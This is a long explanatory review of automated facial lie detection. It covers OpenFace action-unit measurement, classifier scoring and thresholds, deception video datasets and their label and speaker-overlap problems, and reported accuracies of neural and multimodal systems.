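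Brief movements were common in honest answers too. Lip stretches within the traditional limit of a fifth of a second occurred 16 times during lies and 145 times during truths, so an observer who treated each one as a sign of lying would have been wrong nine times out of ten. The truthful footage was more than 13 times as long, which makes the rates about eight a minute for lies and five a minute for truths. That difference is in the predicted direction, but 16 lip stretches in two minutes of footage are too few to establish it.

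The show's format may also have affected the results. Because a lie ended the game, each contestant's lie came last, in answer to a question more personal than most of the earlier ones. Embarrassment at the question might have changed the contestant's face whether or not the answer was honest. The researchers also found that the two sides of the face moved less in sync during lies, but the lying clips averaged 7.8 seconds and the truthful ones 105.5 seconds, and this difference in length might have affected the measure.

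The labels of who lied are also doubtful because they came from a polygraph, whose reliability is disputed. If the polygraph wrongly marked a contestant as lying, the data recorded that contestant as a liar. Shen and colleagues acknowledged the debate over polygraphs and called their work a preliminary exploration. They also trained programs to classify the frames. On new contestants, the programs were right 85% to 87% of the time, but always answering "true" would have been right about 94% of the time.

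### What people do when they want to look like liars

Zhou and colleagues separated the expressions people make when lying from those they imagine liars make by having people tell the truth while trying to seem dishonest. Forty students at Fudan University in Shanghai played the end of a card game in which nobody wants to be left with the joker. Each student held two cards, one of them the joker. Before taking a card, an opponent asked whether it was safe, and the student always answered "safe".

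The game had three versions. In the plain truth version, the card was safe and the player wanted the opponent to believe it. In simple deception, the card was the joker and the player wanted the opponent to take it. In sophisticated deception, the card was again safe, but the player wanted the opponent to suspect a lie and take the joker instead. The players knew that strangers would later judge their recordings and that they could win money by fooling these judges.

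The researchers photographed each player and filmed short clips with and without speech, then used OpenFace to measure 25 features of the face and eyes. Only two of these features were stronger in simple deception than in the plain truth.

| Action unit | Plain truth | Simple deception | Truth meant to look like a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU15, lip corners down | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| AU17, chin raised | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
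| AU12, lip corners up | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.30 |
| AU6, cheeks raised | 0.65 | 0.59 | 1.15 |

When players told the truth but wanted to look dishonest, 13 features were stronger than when they simply told the truth. These players smiled more broadly, raised their cheeks and looked to the side. Players who simply lied did not look away more than honest players did, contrary to the popular belief that liars avert their eyes.

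The raised chin was also among the stronger cues in DePaulo's survey, so it could be a real, small effect. But when Zhou and colleagues looked at photographs and clips separately, the difference between simple lies and plain truths held only in the photographs. With 25 features to compare, one or two would be likely to differ by chance alone at the usual significance threshold.

The players were unaware of some of their own behaviour, as the leakage theory would predict. They thought they had tightened their lips more when lying than when telling the truth, but the camera measured almost no difference. They did not report the changes in AU15 and AU17 that the program detected when they lied. So software can detect movements that people don't know they are making, even if those movements turn out to be weak evidence of honesty or lying.

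A one-word bluff in a card game differs greatly from a police interview. The players had little to lose and time to think about their expressions beforehand, and all three versions, including the honest one, were performances to some degree. The experiment is still relevant to researchers who collect recordings, because people asked to act like liars may imitate the popular image of a liar, and a program trained on those recordings would learn that image.

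The results also conflict with those from the televised pleas. In the pleas, pulling down the lip corners (AU15) was associated with honesty, presumably because the honest people were really sad. In the card game, it was one of only two movements that increased with lying. The findings could both be right, since card players have no grief to show, but a rule that treats AU15 as a sign of lying would not work in both situations.

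### Does an expression identify an emotion?

In a large 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues questioned the link between emotion and facial movement on which the leakage theory depends. They found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and often make that face for other reasons. Angry people scowl only about 30% of the time, for example, and people also scowl when they are concentrating hard. The researchers argued that facial movements, though not random, vary too much with the situation, the person and the culture for anyone to read a specific emotion from the face alone.

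Part of the dispute concerns how researchers ask people to interpret expressions. Simhon, Meiran and colleagues (2025) recount its history in *Beyond Valence and Arousal*. Ekman and Friesen showed photographs to people with little exposure to Western culture and had them choose from a set of options. These participants mostly matched faces and emotions as Western participants did, which seemed to show that the expressions were universal. When later researchers let people in such communities describe the faces in their own words, the agreement on specific emotions disappeared, leaving only agreement on how pleasant and how agitated the person felt.

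Those two dimensions, which psychologists call core affect, can be enough to pass a multiple-choice test. A viewer who sees only that someone is upset and highly aroused will probably choose "afraid" if the options are "happy", "sad" and "afraid". On this view, a camera pointed at a suspect could at best show that he is upset, and an innocent suspect is likely to be upset too.

Defenders of basic emotion theory, among them Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, reply that critics have refuted only a narrow version of it. Older experiments matched about six emotions to six fixed poses, usually in photographs. Real expressions unfold over time, come with changes in voice and posture, and may convey many more than six emotions. If so, a poor match between a single pose and a single feeling would show only that researchers had looked for the wrong patterns.

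Simhon and colleagues tested whether the face contains more information than people can see. They showed 110 Israeli students short videos chosen to cause disgust, fear, amusement, sexual desire or no particular emotion. Three cameras recorded each face in ordinary light, near-infrared and heat, so the measurements included blood flow and temperature as well as movement. A program trained on 109 of the students predicted which type of video the remaining student was watching, and the researchers repeated this for every student. The program was right 43.65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The researchers reported that pleasantness and arousal could not fully explain this accuracy, which favours the defenders.

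The program was still wrong more often than right, even though the conditions were much easier than in an interview. The students rested their heads on a support, did not speak and had no reason to hide what they felt. The program recognised 39.79% of the cases of fear, the emotion that matters most to the leakage theory. It also relied partly on heat and near-infrared signals, which an ordinary video camera would not record.

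## How does software turn a video of a face into a lie score?

Most facial lie detectors have two parts. The first measures the face in every frame of a video, and the second, the classifier, combines the measurements into a number that should be higher for lies. The measuring program learns from pictures in which trained people have coded the action units, and the classifier learns from clips that someone has labelled "lie" or "truth".

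OpenFace, the main example here, is the free program that produced the measurements in the game-show and card-game studies. Its 2018 version needs only a webcam and an ordinary computer (Baltrušaitis, Zadeh and colleagues, *OpenFace 2.0*).

### Measuring the face

Suppose a detective asks a man whether he was at a warehouse on Friday night. The man answers for ten seconds in front of a camera that records 30 frames a second, so OpenFace receives 300 frames.

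OpenFace finds the face in the first frame of the video and places 68 landmarks on it, for example along the brows and lips. In later frames, it starts from the landmarks' previous positions, and a small neural network checks whether OpenFace has lost the face and must search again. OpenFace calculates the angle of the head from the landmarks. It also locates the eyelids and pupils, and takes the direction from the centre of each eyeball to its pupil as the direction of gaze.

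OpenFace then rotates and rescales the face to fit a standard image of 112 by 112 pixels, so that the corners of the mouth are always in roughly the same place. It records the direction of the light and dark edges in each small patch of the image, because these edges change when, for example, a frown creases the skin between the brows. It also records the shape formed by the landmarks. For each action unit, a simple model takes a weighted sum of all these numbers. The weights come from six collections of faces with coded action units, and none of the collections concerns lying.

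For almost every action unit, OpenFace estimates both presence, as either 0 or 1, and intensity, on a continuous scale from 0 (absent) through 1 (barely there) to 5 (as strong as possible). The program's documentation, *Action Units*, warns that separate models produce the two estimates and can disagree. For example, one model may mark a movement as absent while the other gives it an intensity above 1.

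OpenFace covers 18 action units but not AU24 (pressing the lips together), even though pressed lips were among the stronger facial cues in DePaulo's survey.

Faces also differ at rest. Some people's mouths turn down, which a program could mistake for AU15 (lowered lip corners). Baltrušaitis, Mahmoud and Robinson note in *Cross-dataset learning and person-specific normalisation for automatic Action Unit detection* that accuracy depends largely on estimating a person's neutral face. OpenFace estimates it from the video, using the median of each measurement as the neutral value and subtracting it. It then lowers all the intensity estimates by a value near the bottom of that person's range.

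This correction works if the face is neutral most of the time. According to the documentation, it may do harm if someone holds one expression throughout. If a suspect is tense for a whole interview, the software could subtract some of that tension as if it were part of his normal face. The correction also doesn't show how he looks when telling the truth, since the video may not contain any truthful answers.

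### From measurements to a score

Answers vary in length, but most simple classifiers need the same number of inputs for every clip, so researchers summarise each measurement over time. *AFFAKT* (2024), a paper on detecting lies in video, describes reducing each OpenFace measurement to 11 statistics per clip before passing them to standard classifiers.

For the man's answer, three summaries are enough to show the method:

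| Measurement | Readings over 300 frames | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| AU17, chin raised | 1.5 in 60 frames, 0 in the rest | average 0.30 |
| AU12, lip corners up | 1.1 in 150 frames, 0.5 in the rest | average 0.80 |
| Sideways angle of the head | varies throughout | standard deviation 8° |

The choice of summary affects which movements are counted. *The Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (2019), an earlier study of deception clips, used a cut-off of 3.0 for action units with an intensity score. That cut-off would remove the man's chin movement from the data, along with most of the faint movements that the leakage theory predicts.

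The classifier gives each summary a weight. During training, it adjusts the weights until clips labelled as lies tend to score higher than clips labelled as truths. One of the simplest classifiers, logistic regression, might arrive at this formula:

z = −0.5 + 2.0 × (AU17 average) − 0.5 × (AU12 average) + 0.1 × (head variation)

For this answer, z = −0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.5. The classifier converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

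score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) = 0.62

The weights describe only the training clips. AU12 has a negative weight because, in this invented example, people smiled more in the truthful clips, after accounting for the other measurements. They may have smiled because they were honest, or because the truthful clips came from friendlier interviews. The score means a 62% chance that the man is lying only if he and his interview resemble the training clips, and if lies are as common in interviews like his as they were in those clips.

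A measurement error in just one second of video can change the result. If half the chin movement came from his speaking, the correct average for AU17 would be 0.15 and the score would be 0.55.

### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to choose a threshold score above which the system marks an answer as a lie. The next table shows how an invented detector might judge 100 lies and 100 truths. At a threshold of 0.50, the detector judges 69% of the answers correctly.

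| Threshold | Lies caught | Lies missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 91 | 9 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 69 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.60 | 54 | 46 | 18 |
| 0.70 | 36 | 64 | 9 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A border agency worried about missing smugglers might choose 0.30, but it would then wrongly flag 64 of every 100 truthful travellers. At 0.70, it would wrongly flag only 9 but miss 64 of every 100 liars. The software would label the man a liar at three of the four thresholds using his score of 0.62, and at two using his corrected score of 0.55.

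The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which can't be determined from the video. Developers should also choose the threshold using different clips from those they use to report accuracy, for the same reason that the signs from the televised pleas needed testing on new pleas.

### How accurate are the muscle readings?

To test OpenFace 2.0, Baltrušaitis and colleagues compared its intensity estimates with human coding of people it had not trained on.

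| Action unit | Correlation with human coding |
|---|---|
| AU12, lip corners up | 0.85 |
| AU4, brows lowered | 0.70 |
| AU6, cheeks raised | 0.59 |
| AU17, chin raised | 0.49 |
| AU15, lip corners down | 0.39 |
| AU20, lips stretched | 0.22 |

The correlation between the program's readings and the human coding averaged 0.59 across the 12 action units tested. It was lowest for AU20, AU15 and AU17, the same three that stood out in the game-show and card-game studies. At a correlation of 0.22, the program's readings account for only about 5% of the variation in the human coding.

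Those findings could still be true. Random measurement error usually makes real differences look smaller, so the true effects could be larger. But errors are not always random. If liars and truth-tellers speak or hold their heads differently, faulty readings can show a difference in muscle movement that doesn't exist.

Newer programs use neural networks at every step. Researchers usually use the F1 score to measure how well a program detects whether a facial movement is present. False alarms and misses both lower the score. If a movement occurs in 100 frames and a program marks 100 frames, 55 of them correctly, its F1 score is 55 out of 100.

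*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 60 and 62 for detecting action units in two laboratory collections, compared with 50 and 53 for OpenFace 2.0. The error in gaze direction for people using laptops fell from 9.1 degrees to 2.6, or from about 16 centimetres to 5 at a distance of one metre. However, the best gaze and action-unit figures come from differently trained versions of the program.

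Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, tested both versions of OpenFace and their own new toolkit on six collections, with these F1 scores:

| Recordings | OpenFace 2.0 | OpenFace 3.0 | OpenAHBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D, laboratory | 70 | 28 | 67 |
| DISFA, laboratory | 48 | 73 | 74 |
| CK+, laboratory | 23 | 24 | 30 |
| CASME2, micro-expressions | 19 | 7 | 32 |
| RAF-AU, everyday pictures | 40 | 58 | 77 |
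| Aff-Wild2, everyday video | 33 | 40 | 53 |
| Average | 39 | 38 | 55 |

Measurement has improved but is still far from dependable. OpenFace 3.0 scored 28 on BP4D in this test and 62 in its developers' own, so the result depends heavily on how researchers run the test. All three programs had also been trained on some of these collections. OpenAHBU had been trained on parts of all six, so its average of 55 may overstate how well it would do in an unfamiliar interview room.

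Wu and colleagues also note that OpenFace 3.0 no longer estimates intensity. The calculation for the man's answer would therefore need the older version or another tool. Intensity estimates have improved only modestly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human coders, OpenAHBU scored 0.71 and 0.73 on two collections, compared with 0.69 and 0.67 for OpenFace 2.0.

The software's errors partly cancel out over a long recording. The psychologist Jeffrey Girard and colleagues compared a program with expert coders on more than 400,000 frames of 80 people getting to know each other. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Your face reveals how you feel*, the correlation was 0.89 for whole sessions but only 0.60 for individual frames. Software is therefore better at measuring how much someone smiled in an interview than at catching a smile that lasts a few frames. It also saves a lot of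 work, since coding one minute of video by hand can take over an hour.

### Speech, head turns and picture quality

Speaking moves many of the muscles that lie-detection software measures. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, reports that measured mouth movement was higher in a speaking stretch than in a silent stretch from the same person 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the collection.

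How people speak also affects the facial readings. *Multimodal Emotion Coupling via Speech-to-Facial and Bodily Gestures in Dyadic Interaction* (2025) found that the pitch and energy of the voice predicted facial movement with a correlation of 0.47, better than measures of emotion did. The link was stronger in the lower and middle face than around the brows and eyes. If liars give shorter or quieter answers, as they may for many reasons, their mouth readings will differ even if their faces show no emotion. A classifier could then appear to detect lying when it is only detecting short answers. Comparing answers with the same wording would help, but suspects seldom provide them.

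When a person's head turns, part of the face disappears from the camera's view and the rest changes shape. *When Stillness Looks Fake* finds that the software tends to measure more mouth movement the more the head rotates, even when the person is silent, though some of that movement may be real. Hu and colleagues tested how well programs chose among eight emotions at different head angles. A leading specialised program was right 63% of the time when the head was within 15 degrees of straight ahead and 57% when it was turned more than 45 degrees. OpenFace 3.0's accuracy fell only from 60% to 59%, so newer training methods can make a program less sensitive to head turns. But OpenFace 3.0 still chose the wrong emotion for about two in five faces that were nearly straight on.

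*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), lists uneven lighting, motion blur, low resolution and anything covering the face as further causes of error. A shadow moving across a cheek changes the light and dark edges that OpenFace uses to detect a crease. Baltrušaitis and colleagues got the best results when the face was at least 100 pixels wide from ear to ear. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers six metres of a corridor, a face 15 centimetres wide spans only 48 pixels.

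Compression is a particular problem for video calls and stored surveillance footage. It saves space by discarding fine texture and small changes between frames, the details that make up a faint expression. Hu and colleagues broke down their results by head angle but not by compression, so their scores don't show how accurate the program would be over a poor connection. All these errors may also be larger for some groups of people than for others.

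### Looking for micro-expressions

A micro-expression that lasts 1/25 of a second fills 1.2 frames at 30 frames a second, so the camera catches it once or, about a fifth of the time, twice. At 200 frames a second it fills 8 frames, enough to show it start, peak and fade. *Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues* (2017), a study of deception over video, used 15 frames a second. At that speed, the camera misses an expression this short about 40% of the time.

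A single frame is hardly enough for a program to distinguish a real expression from a momentary misreading. Wu and colleagues left micro-expression analysis out of their toolkit because it needs special recordings, such as high-speed video.

Programs designed for the task analyze motion instead of single pictures. *Micro-AU CLIP*, by Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), compares the frame where the expression starts with the frame where it peaks and calculates how far each point has moved. It then analyzes the area around each muscle separately, because the movements are too weak to stand out across the whole face. Finally, it factors in which movements usually occur together, so that a clear AU12 makes a doubtful AU6 more likely. But a person or another program must first find the starting and peak frames among the 720,000 in a one-hour interview filmed at 200 frames a second.

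### Systems that skip the muscle readings

Some developers give the pictures directly to a neural network, which learns its own features. *A Comparative Study on Face/Body-Based Lie Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one such network did better on courtroom recordings when the input showed the whole body. This approach can pick up patterns that FACS doesn't describe, but the pictures also contain clothes, furniture and lighting, and it is hard to tell which of these the network uses. In *Exploring facial cues*, Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) take an intermediate approach, training separate networks to measure gaze and other facial cues, then passing the results to a classifier.

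Other systems also analyze voice and words. Xun Lin and colleagues ran a 2025 competition for systems that combine video, sound and text (Lin, 2025). *DecepBench* (2025) adds transcripts to about 1,700 game-show clips. Adding voice and words makes sense because people also detect lies better from these than from faces. But it makes the results harder to interpret, because a combined system may be accurate even if its facial analysis contributes nothing. Developers can check this by removing the facial data and measuring how much accuracy falls.

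The newest designs use multimodal language models, which accept video and sound and answer in sentences. In *DeceptionX*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one to describe the evidence, reason about it and give a verdict. They first taught it to connect video and sound with text, then had it imitate worked examples. In the last stage, the model gained 1.5 points for a correct verdict, lost 1 point for a wrong one, and gained points when its description of the evidence resembled a reference description.

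Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that investigators need a chain of evidence they can check, not just a label, but these justifications only partly meet that need. A language model wrote most of the reference material, with people helping and checking, so the reward for evidence measures agreement with that material rather than whether a gaze shift or vocal tremor had anything to do with lying. On one set of laboratory recordings, the model scored 79 out of 100 for matching the reference evidence, but only 61% of its verdicts were correct, so some convincing descriptions must have accompanied wrong verdicts. An investigator can check whether the man looked away as described, but it would be much harder to check whether that movement influenced the verdict, or whether it should have.

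### Why better muscle readings may not catch more lies

The measurements are not specific to deception. *Beyond Questionnaires* (2025) describes the same procedure as in the warehouse example, with OpenFace intensities reduced to averages, ranges and similar statistics, but the labels concerned social anxiety, so a classifier trained on them learns to score anxiety. If the people recorded lying were also more anxious than those recorded telling the truth, a "lie detector" trained on those recordings could also learn to score anxiety, even with perfect muscle readings.

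The interpretation of a movement can also be wrong. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) tested the idea that fake smiles would show a strong AU12 with a weak AU6. Instead, the two action units rose and fell together in both truthful and deceptive clips, and individuals differed considerably.

Different programs can also give different results for the same behaviour. In *Exploring Deception Using Automatically Detected Facial Action Units*, Vinkemeier (2020) ran OpenFace and a neural action-unit detector on the same videos of poker players and found only limited overlap between their results. She then filmed 373 people who rolled a virtual die and could lie about the result to earn more. The software detected few facial movements, and its false detections formed distinct patterns, so she studied head movement instead.

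*Comparing OpenFace and Deep Learning Models for Deception Detection in Video Calls* (Dinges, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of OpenFace and neural detectors for measuring action units. The researchers tried both on recordings of mock online sales meetings, in which they had instructed participants to deceive, and on recordings from real trials. The university's project page, *The Impact of AI-Powered Lie Detection in Negotiations* (OVGU), gives exaggerated product claims as an example of the deception the project studies.

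The neural detectors measured action units more accurately on large benchmarks and detected deception better in the trial recordings, but OpenFace worked best in the sales meetings. Dinges and colleagues point out that OpenFace captures action units the neural detectors did not supply. The controlled setting may also have helped it, since the neural detectors' greater robustness matters less when the video is good. Because the participants lied on instruction, OpenFace's success in the meetings may not carry over to salespeople who choose to deceive a customer.

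## How accurate are the systems on the recordings they were developed with?

Reported accuracies for video lie detectors range from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 93%. Most come from within-dataset tests, in which researchers train and test a program on different clips from the same collection of recordings. They usually use cross-validation, which means splitting the clips into equal parts, training on all but one, testing on the part left out, and repeating until they have tested every part. This makes good use of a small collection, but the training and test clips share whatever is peculiar to that collection, including systematic mistakes in the labels.

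### Where the recordings and labels come from

Five collections appear again and again in this research. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, give these counts:

| Collection | Speakers | Lies | Truths | What the speakers do | Majority-class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 56 | 61 | 60 | testify in court | 50% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 162 | 163 | describe a picture | 50% |
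| MU3D | 80 | 160 | 160 | describe people they know | 50% |
| DOLOS | 213 | 899 | 776 | tell a story on a game show | 54% |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 862 | 187 | describe an object on a game show | 82% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, matters most for Box of Lies, where lies far outnumber truths.

Bag-of-Lies and MU3D (the Miami University Deception Detection Database) were recorded in laboratories. In MU3D, each person was told to make four videos, some honest and some deceptive, about people they liked or disliked. In Bag-of-Lies, people described pictures truthfully or falsely while researchers recorded their gaze and brain activity. The labels of truth and lie in both are about as accurate as they can be, but the speakers had little to lose.

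DOLOS and Box of Lies come from television. *SVC 2026* (2026), a report on a lie-detection competition, traces the DOLOS clips to a British comedy game show on YouTube. Such shows reveal the truth as part of the game, so these labels are fairly reliable too. But the contestants are there to entertain, and some may exaggerate, like the card players who smiled and looked away when they wanted to seem dishonest. The Box of Lies recordings were also poor enough that *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2024) cleaned them before use.

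The trial collection is the closest of the five to a police interview. Its clips average 28 seconds. According to *SVC 2025* (2025), a report on the previous year's competition, they include footage of well-known cases such as the murder trial of Jodi Arias, defendants' statements from crime programmes, and testimony from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people.

The makers of the collection explain their labels in a later paper, *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues). When a defendant was found guilty, they took deceptive clips from the defendant and truthful clips from witnesses at the same trial. Sometimes they took both from the same suspect, using a denial of the crime as the deceptive clip and answers about facts the police had verified as the truthful one. They labelled testimony in favour of a guilty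 suspect as deceptive and statements by exonerated people as truthful.

### Why a verdict says little about a single clip

A court decides whether the evidence proves a charge, not whether the defendant was lying during a particular 28 seconds. Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues (2015), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Clues for Real-life Deception Detection*, used verdicts in the same way for a related collection of trial and television clips. In one trial clip they give as an example of deception, a defendant recalls having a drink or two in a bar, going onto the dance floor and being a trained dancer. All of this could be true even if the defendant was guilty.

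Verdicts can also be wrong, as the exonerated people in the collection show. If the researchers had filmed these people at their original trials and relied on the verdicts, they would have labelled honest denials as lies. An acquittal doesn't prove honesty either, because it may only mean the prosecution failed to prove its case. And a witness who supports a guilty defendant may be mistaken rather than lying.

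The labels may also partly reflect how honest people seemed to a jury, because jurors watch the defendant and may be more likely to convict someone who looks cold or nervous. A program could then match the labels well by learning what jurors distrust.

Şen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to be certain of the truth about every clip. They therefore combined each person's clips and tried to separate 24 deceptive people from 35 truthful ones, using the trial outcomes as labels. Trial outcomes are better suited to labeling people than clips, since a verdict applies to a person. But the system is then predicting whether a court convicted someone rather than whether they are lying, and the method still assumes that the courts were right.

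Wrong labels also limit how high a meaningful score can be. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect lie detector would agree with only 90% of them.

### What the programs score

In *High-Stakes Deception Detection Based on Facial Expressions* (2014), Su and Levine reported what they believed was the first attempt to use computer vision to detect high-stakes lies from facial expressions. They collected 324 clips of people involved in serious criminal cases, such as murders and kidnappings, and labelled them according to the later trials. Their program tracked blinks, eyebrow movements, wrinkles and the corners of the mouth. In five-fold cross-validation, it classified 76.92% of the clips correctly, whereas always answering "lie" would have been correct for 51%.

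Su and Levine compared this result with 80.9%, the best score they knew of for an experienced interrogator, but the interrogator had judged different recordings. They found many of their clips using a list from Stephen Porter of people who had made televised pleas, and chose which muscle movements to measure partly from his team's findings about those same people. Good accuracy on these clips therefore does not independently support those facial signs, which later failed as a set when tested on new pleas.

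Newer programs get very different results on different collections of recordings. Huang and colleagues built DecepGPT from a multimodal language model to analyze both video and sound. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Miah, Anika and colleagues trained a neural network on video alone, using four-fold cross-validation. They also tested two general multimodal models without giving them any labelled examples, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

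| System | Input | Trial clips | Bag-of-Lies | MU3D | DOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecepGPT | video and sound | 87.82% | 63.46% | 61.25% | 73.23% |
| Neural network (Miah and colleagues) | video | 82.09% | – | 54.06% | – |
| GPT-4o (Huang and colleagues) | video | – | 57.14% | 54.12% | 66.38% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video (Miah and colleagues) | video | 52.06% | – | 50.00% | – |
| Qwen2-VL (Miah and colleagues) | video | 51.24% | – | 50.31% | – |

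The contrast is clearest for the neural network, which Miah and colleagues trained separately on each collection using the same design. It classified 82% of the trial clips correctly but only 54% of the MU3D clips. With 320 MU3D clips, 54% is within the range that guessing would often produce.

The higher stakes in the trial clips may not be the only reason for the gap. Defendants have far more to fear than people describing someone they dislike, but the trial clips are also easier to classify without any view of the face. When Miah and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the transcripts and a few labelled examples, it correctly classified 79.55% of the trial clips and 55.70% of the MU3D clips.

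Some transcripts make the label almost obvious. In one truthful clip from the related collection, a man says he was sentenced to forty to sixty years for a crime he didn't commit, and describes refusing to show remorse for it. A reader can guess that he is an exonerated prisoner. The images may contain similar hints, since an interview for the Innocence Project probably doesn't look like a defendant's testimony in court. The network from Miah and colleagues received features of each whole frame, so it could use the room, the clothes or the speaker's gender to predict the label. Clip length can also help, since truthful clips in the related collection averaged 33 seconds and deceptive ones 22.

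*GenLie* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the stakes explain the high scores. Its program, which uses only video, was right about 93.39% of the trial clips. The researchers also tested it on two larger Chinese collections. On MDPE, which is low-stakes, it scored 63.01%, while rival programs that never answered "lie" scored 60%. On SEUMLD, which contains 3,224 segments of conversation that the researchers describe as high-stakes, it scored 64.17%, slightly less than the 65.5% it would have got by always answering "truth". If high stakes made faces easy to read, the program should have done much better on SEUMLD.

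When one answer is much more common than the other, accuracy can hide some of a program's ability. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how often their program would score a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truth. It would do so about 59% of the time on SEUMLD and 60% on MDPE, compared with 50% for guessing. The program had learned something, but far less than the 99% on the trial clips would suggest.

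Huang and colleagues' new collection contains 1,695 clips from versions of the game show *To Tell the Truth* in four countries. In the show, one person truthfully states a profession and two impostors claim the same one. Two thirds of the clips are lies, so always answering "lie" would be correct about 67% of the time. DecepGPT averaged less than that, 62.58%, when Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on clips from the same country.

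### What the better results might mean

The 73.23% on DOLOS is harder to dismiss. The majority-class score is only 54%, and with 1,675 clips, the gap is not plausibly due to luck. GPT-4o scored 66.38% without sound or any training on the clips, higher than some specialised programs that had both. Something visible in these clips is probably associated with lying, at least when contestants tell far-fetched stories to amuse an audience.

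DecepGPT probably doesn't rely on micro-expressions, because Huang and colleagues gave it only eight still frames per clip. For a trial clip of average length, that is one frame every three and a half seconds, so the program would almost always miss an expression lasting a fifth of a second. The program also receives the audio, and hearing a speaker helps human judges more than seeing the face does.

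DecepGPT describes the evidence for each verdict, and Huang and colleagues had people check 100 of these reports for invented observations and faulty reasoning. They give an example where a false description supported an unreliable conclusion. Such checks can expose some errors, but as with DeceptionX, an accurate description may still have nothing to do with lying.

With video alone, the general models scored close to chance on the trial clips and MU3D. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's scores on MU3D match those of a program that gives the same answer for every clip. When Miah and colleagues added transcripts, both models rose to about 64% on the trial clips but stayed below 53% on MU3D, which again suggests that the words in the trial clips reveal a lot about whether the speaker is lying.

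These models are far behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Even Huang and colleagues' March 2026 comparison used GPT-4o and Qwen-Omni as its general commercial models. The near-chance scores therefore apply to older systems, and a current model might use the video better. It might also identify a famous defendant and answer from the published verdict, so researchers would need to test it on people whose cases were never public.

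### Recognising the speaker instead of the lie

The trial collection has about two clips per speaker. If one of a speaker's clips is in the training set and another is in the test set, a program can learn to associate the speaker's face or the courtroom with the label "lie". It can then classify the second clip correctly without having learned anything about lying. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all of a speaker's clips in the same set.

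Zhang and colleagues tested GenLie by leaving out one trial clip at a time and training on the other 120. It classified 113 of the 121 clips correctly (93.39%), but the training clips often included the same speaker as the test clip. The researchers added a component that discourages the program from identifying people, and they report that it was particularly important on the trial clips because of "speaker bias". This may reduce the problem, but testing on speakers absent from the training set is a more direct safeguard. Huang and colleagues don't say how they divided the trial clips for their score of 87.82%.

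Accuracy might be much lower when a system is tested on people it wasn't trained on. An earlier team used OpenFace measurements with two standard classifiers and reported accuracies of 71.07% and 73.55%. They left out one clip at a time for testing, so the system could train on other clips of the same person. Ngô, Mandira and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos*, repeated the work but left out one person at a time, and the accuracies fell to 55% and 50%.

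Speaker overlap may not explain the whole drop. Ngô and colleagues also discarded 40 of the 121 clips, because the software couldn't find facial landmarks or the speaker wasn't in the picture, and balanced the number of lies and truths in training. But the lower figures come from the better test, and they are close to chance.

Their own program was more accurate on new speakers, at 72.8%. It reconstructed each face in three dimensions and followed the changes over time, so it may have captured movements that OpenFace missed. But its inputs also included face shape, skin reflectance and scene lighting, which could help a program distinguish kinds of people or places. The study doesn't separate the effect of these inputs from that of facial movement.

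Şen and colleagues, who also judged each person separately, reached 83.05% accuracy with a system that used words, voice and gestures. People had transcribed the speech and coded the gestures. The fully automatic version reached almost 73%, compared with 59% for always answering "truthful". The system did better than the average untrained person, but since it combined several kinds of information, its accuracy doesn't show what the face contributed.

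### A job-interview study with 1,331 clips from 121 people

Comparisons between programs and human judges are most useful when both assess the same recordings. Monaro and colleagues (2022) compared machine-learning models with human judges this way, using videotaped interviews. Suen, Hung and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with real job applicants in Taiwan in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*.

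The 121 applicants recorded answers to five questions for a company's automated interview. Afterwards, they told the researchers in confidence how much they had promoted themselves honestly, defended themselves honestly, invented or embellished things, and hidden unfavourable information. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these four ratings from facial expressions and head movements. The correlations between its predictions and the applicants' ratings ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

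These correlations are probably much too high. Suen and colleagues cut each interview into 11 five-minute clips, starting one minute apart, so neighbouring clips shared four minutes of footage. They then randomly assigned 80% of the data to training. If they divided the data clip by clip, the chance that a test clip had none of the same person's other ten clips in the training set was 0.2 to the power of 10, or about one in ten million. A model could then predict the ratings by recognising the applicant, because the ratings applied to the whole interview.

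The researchers also tried the program on 30 applicants whose videos they had not used to develop it. The correlations fell to between 0.53 and 0.72, still far better than those of the human interviewers, whose ratings of the same 30 people had correlations of −0.26 to 0.15 with the applicants' own. With so few people, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.53 runs from about 0.2 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be weak or strong but is unlikely to be zero.

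This is one of the more favourable results for facial analysis, because the program used no words or voice, the interviews were real and the test included new people. But it doesn't show that the program could tell which answers were false, because the applicants rated their behaviour as a whole, and some may have been more willing than others to admit to lying.

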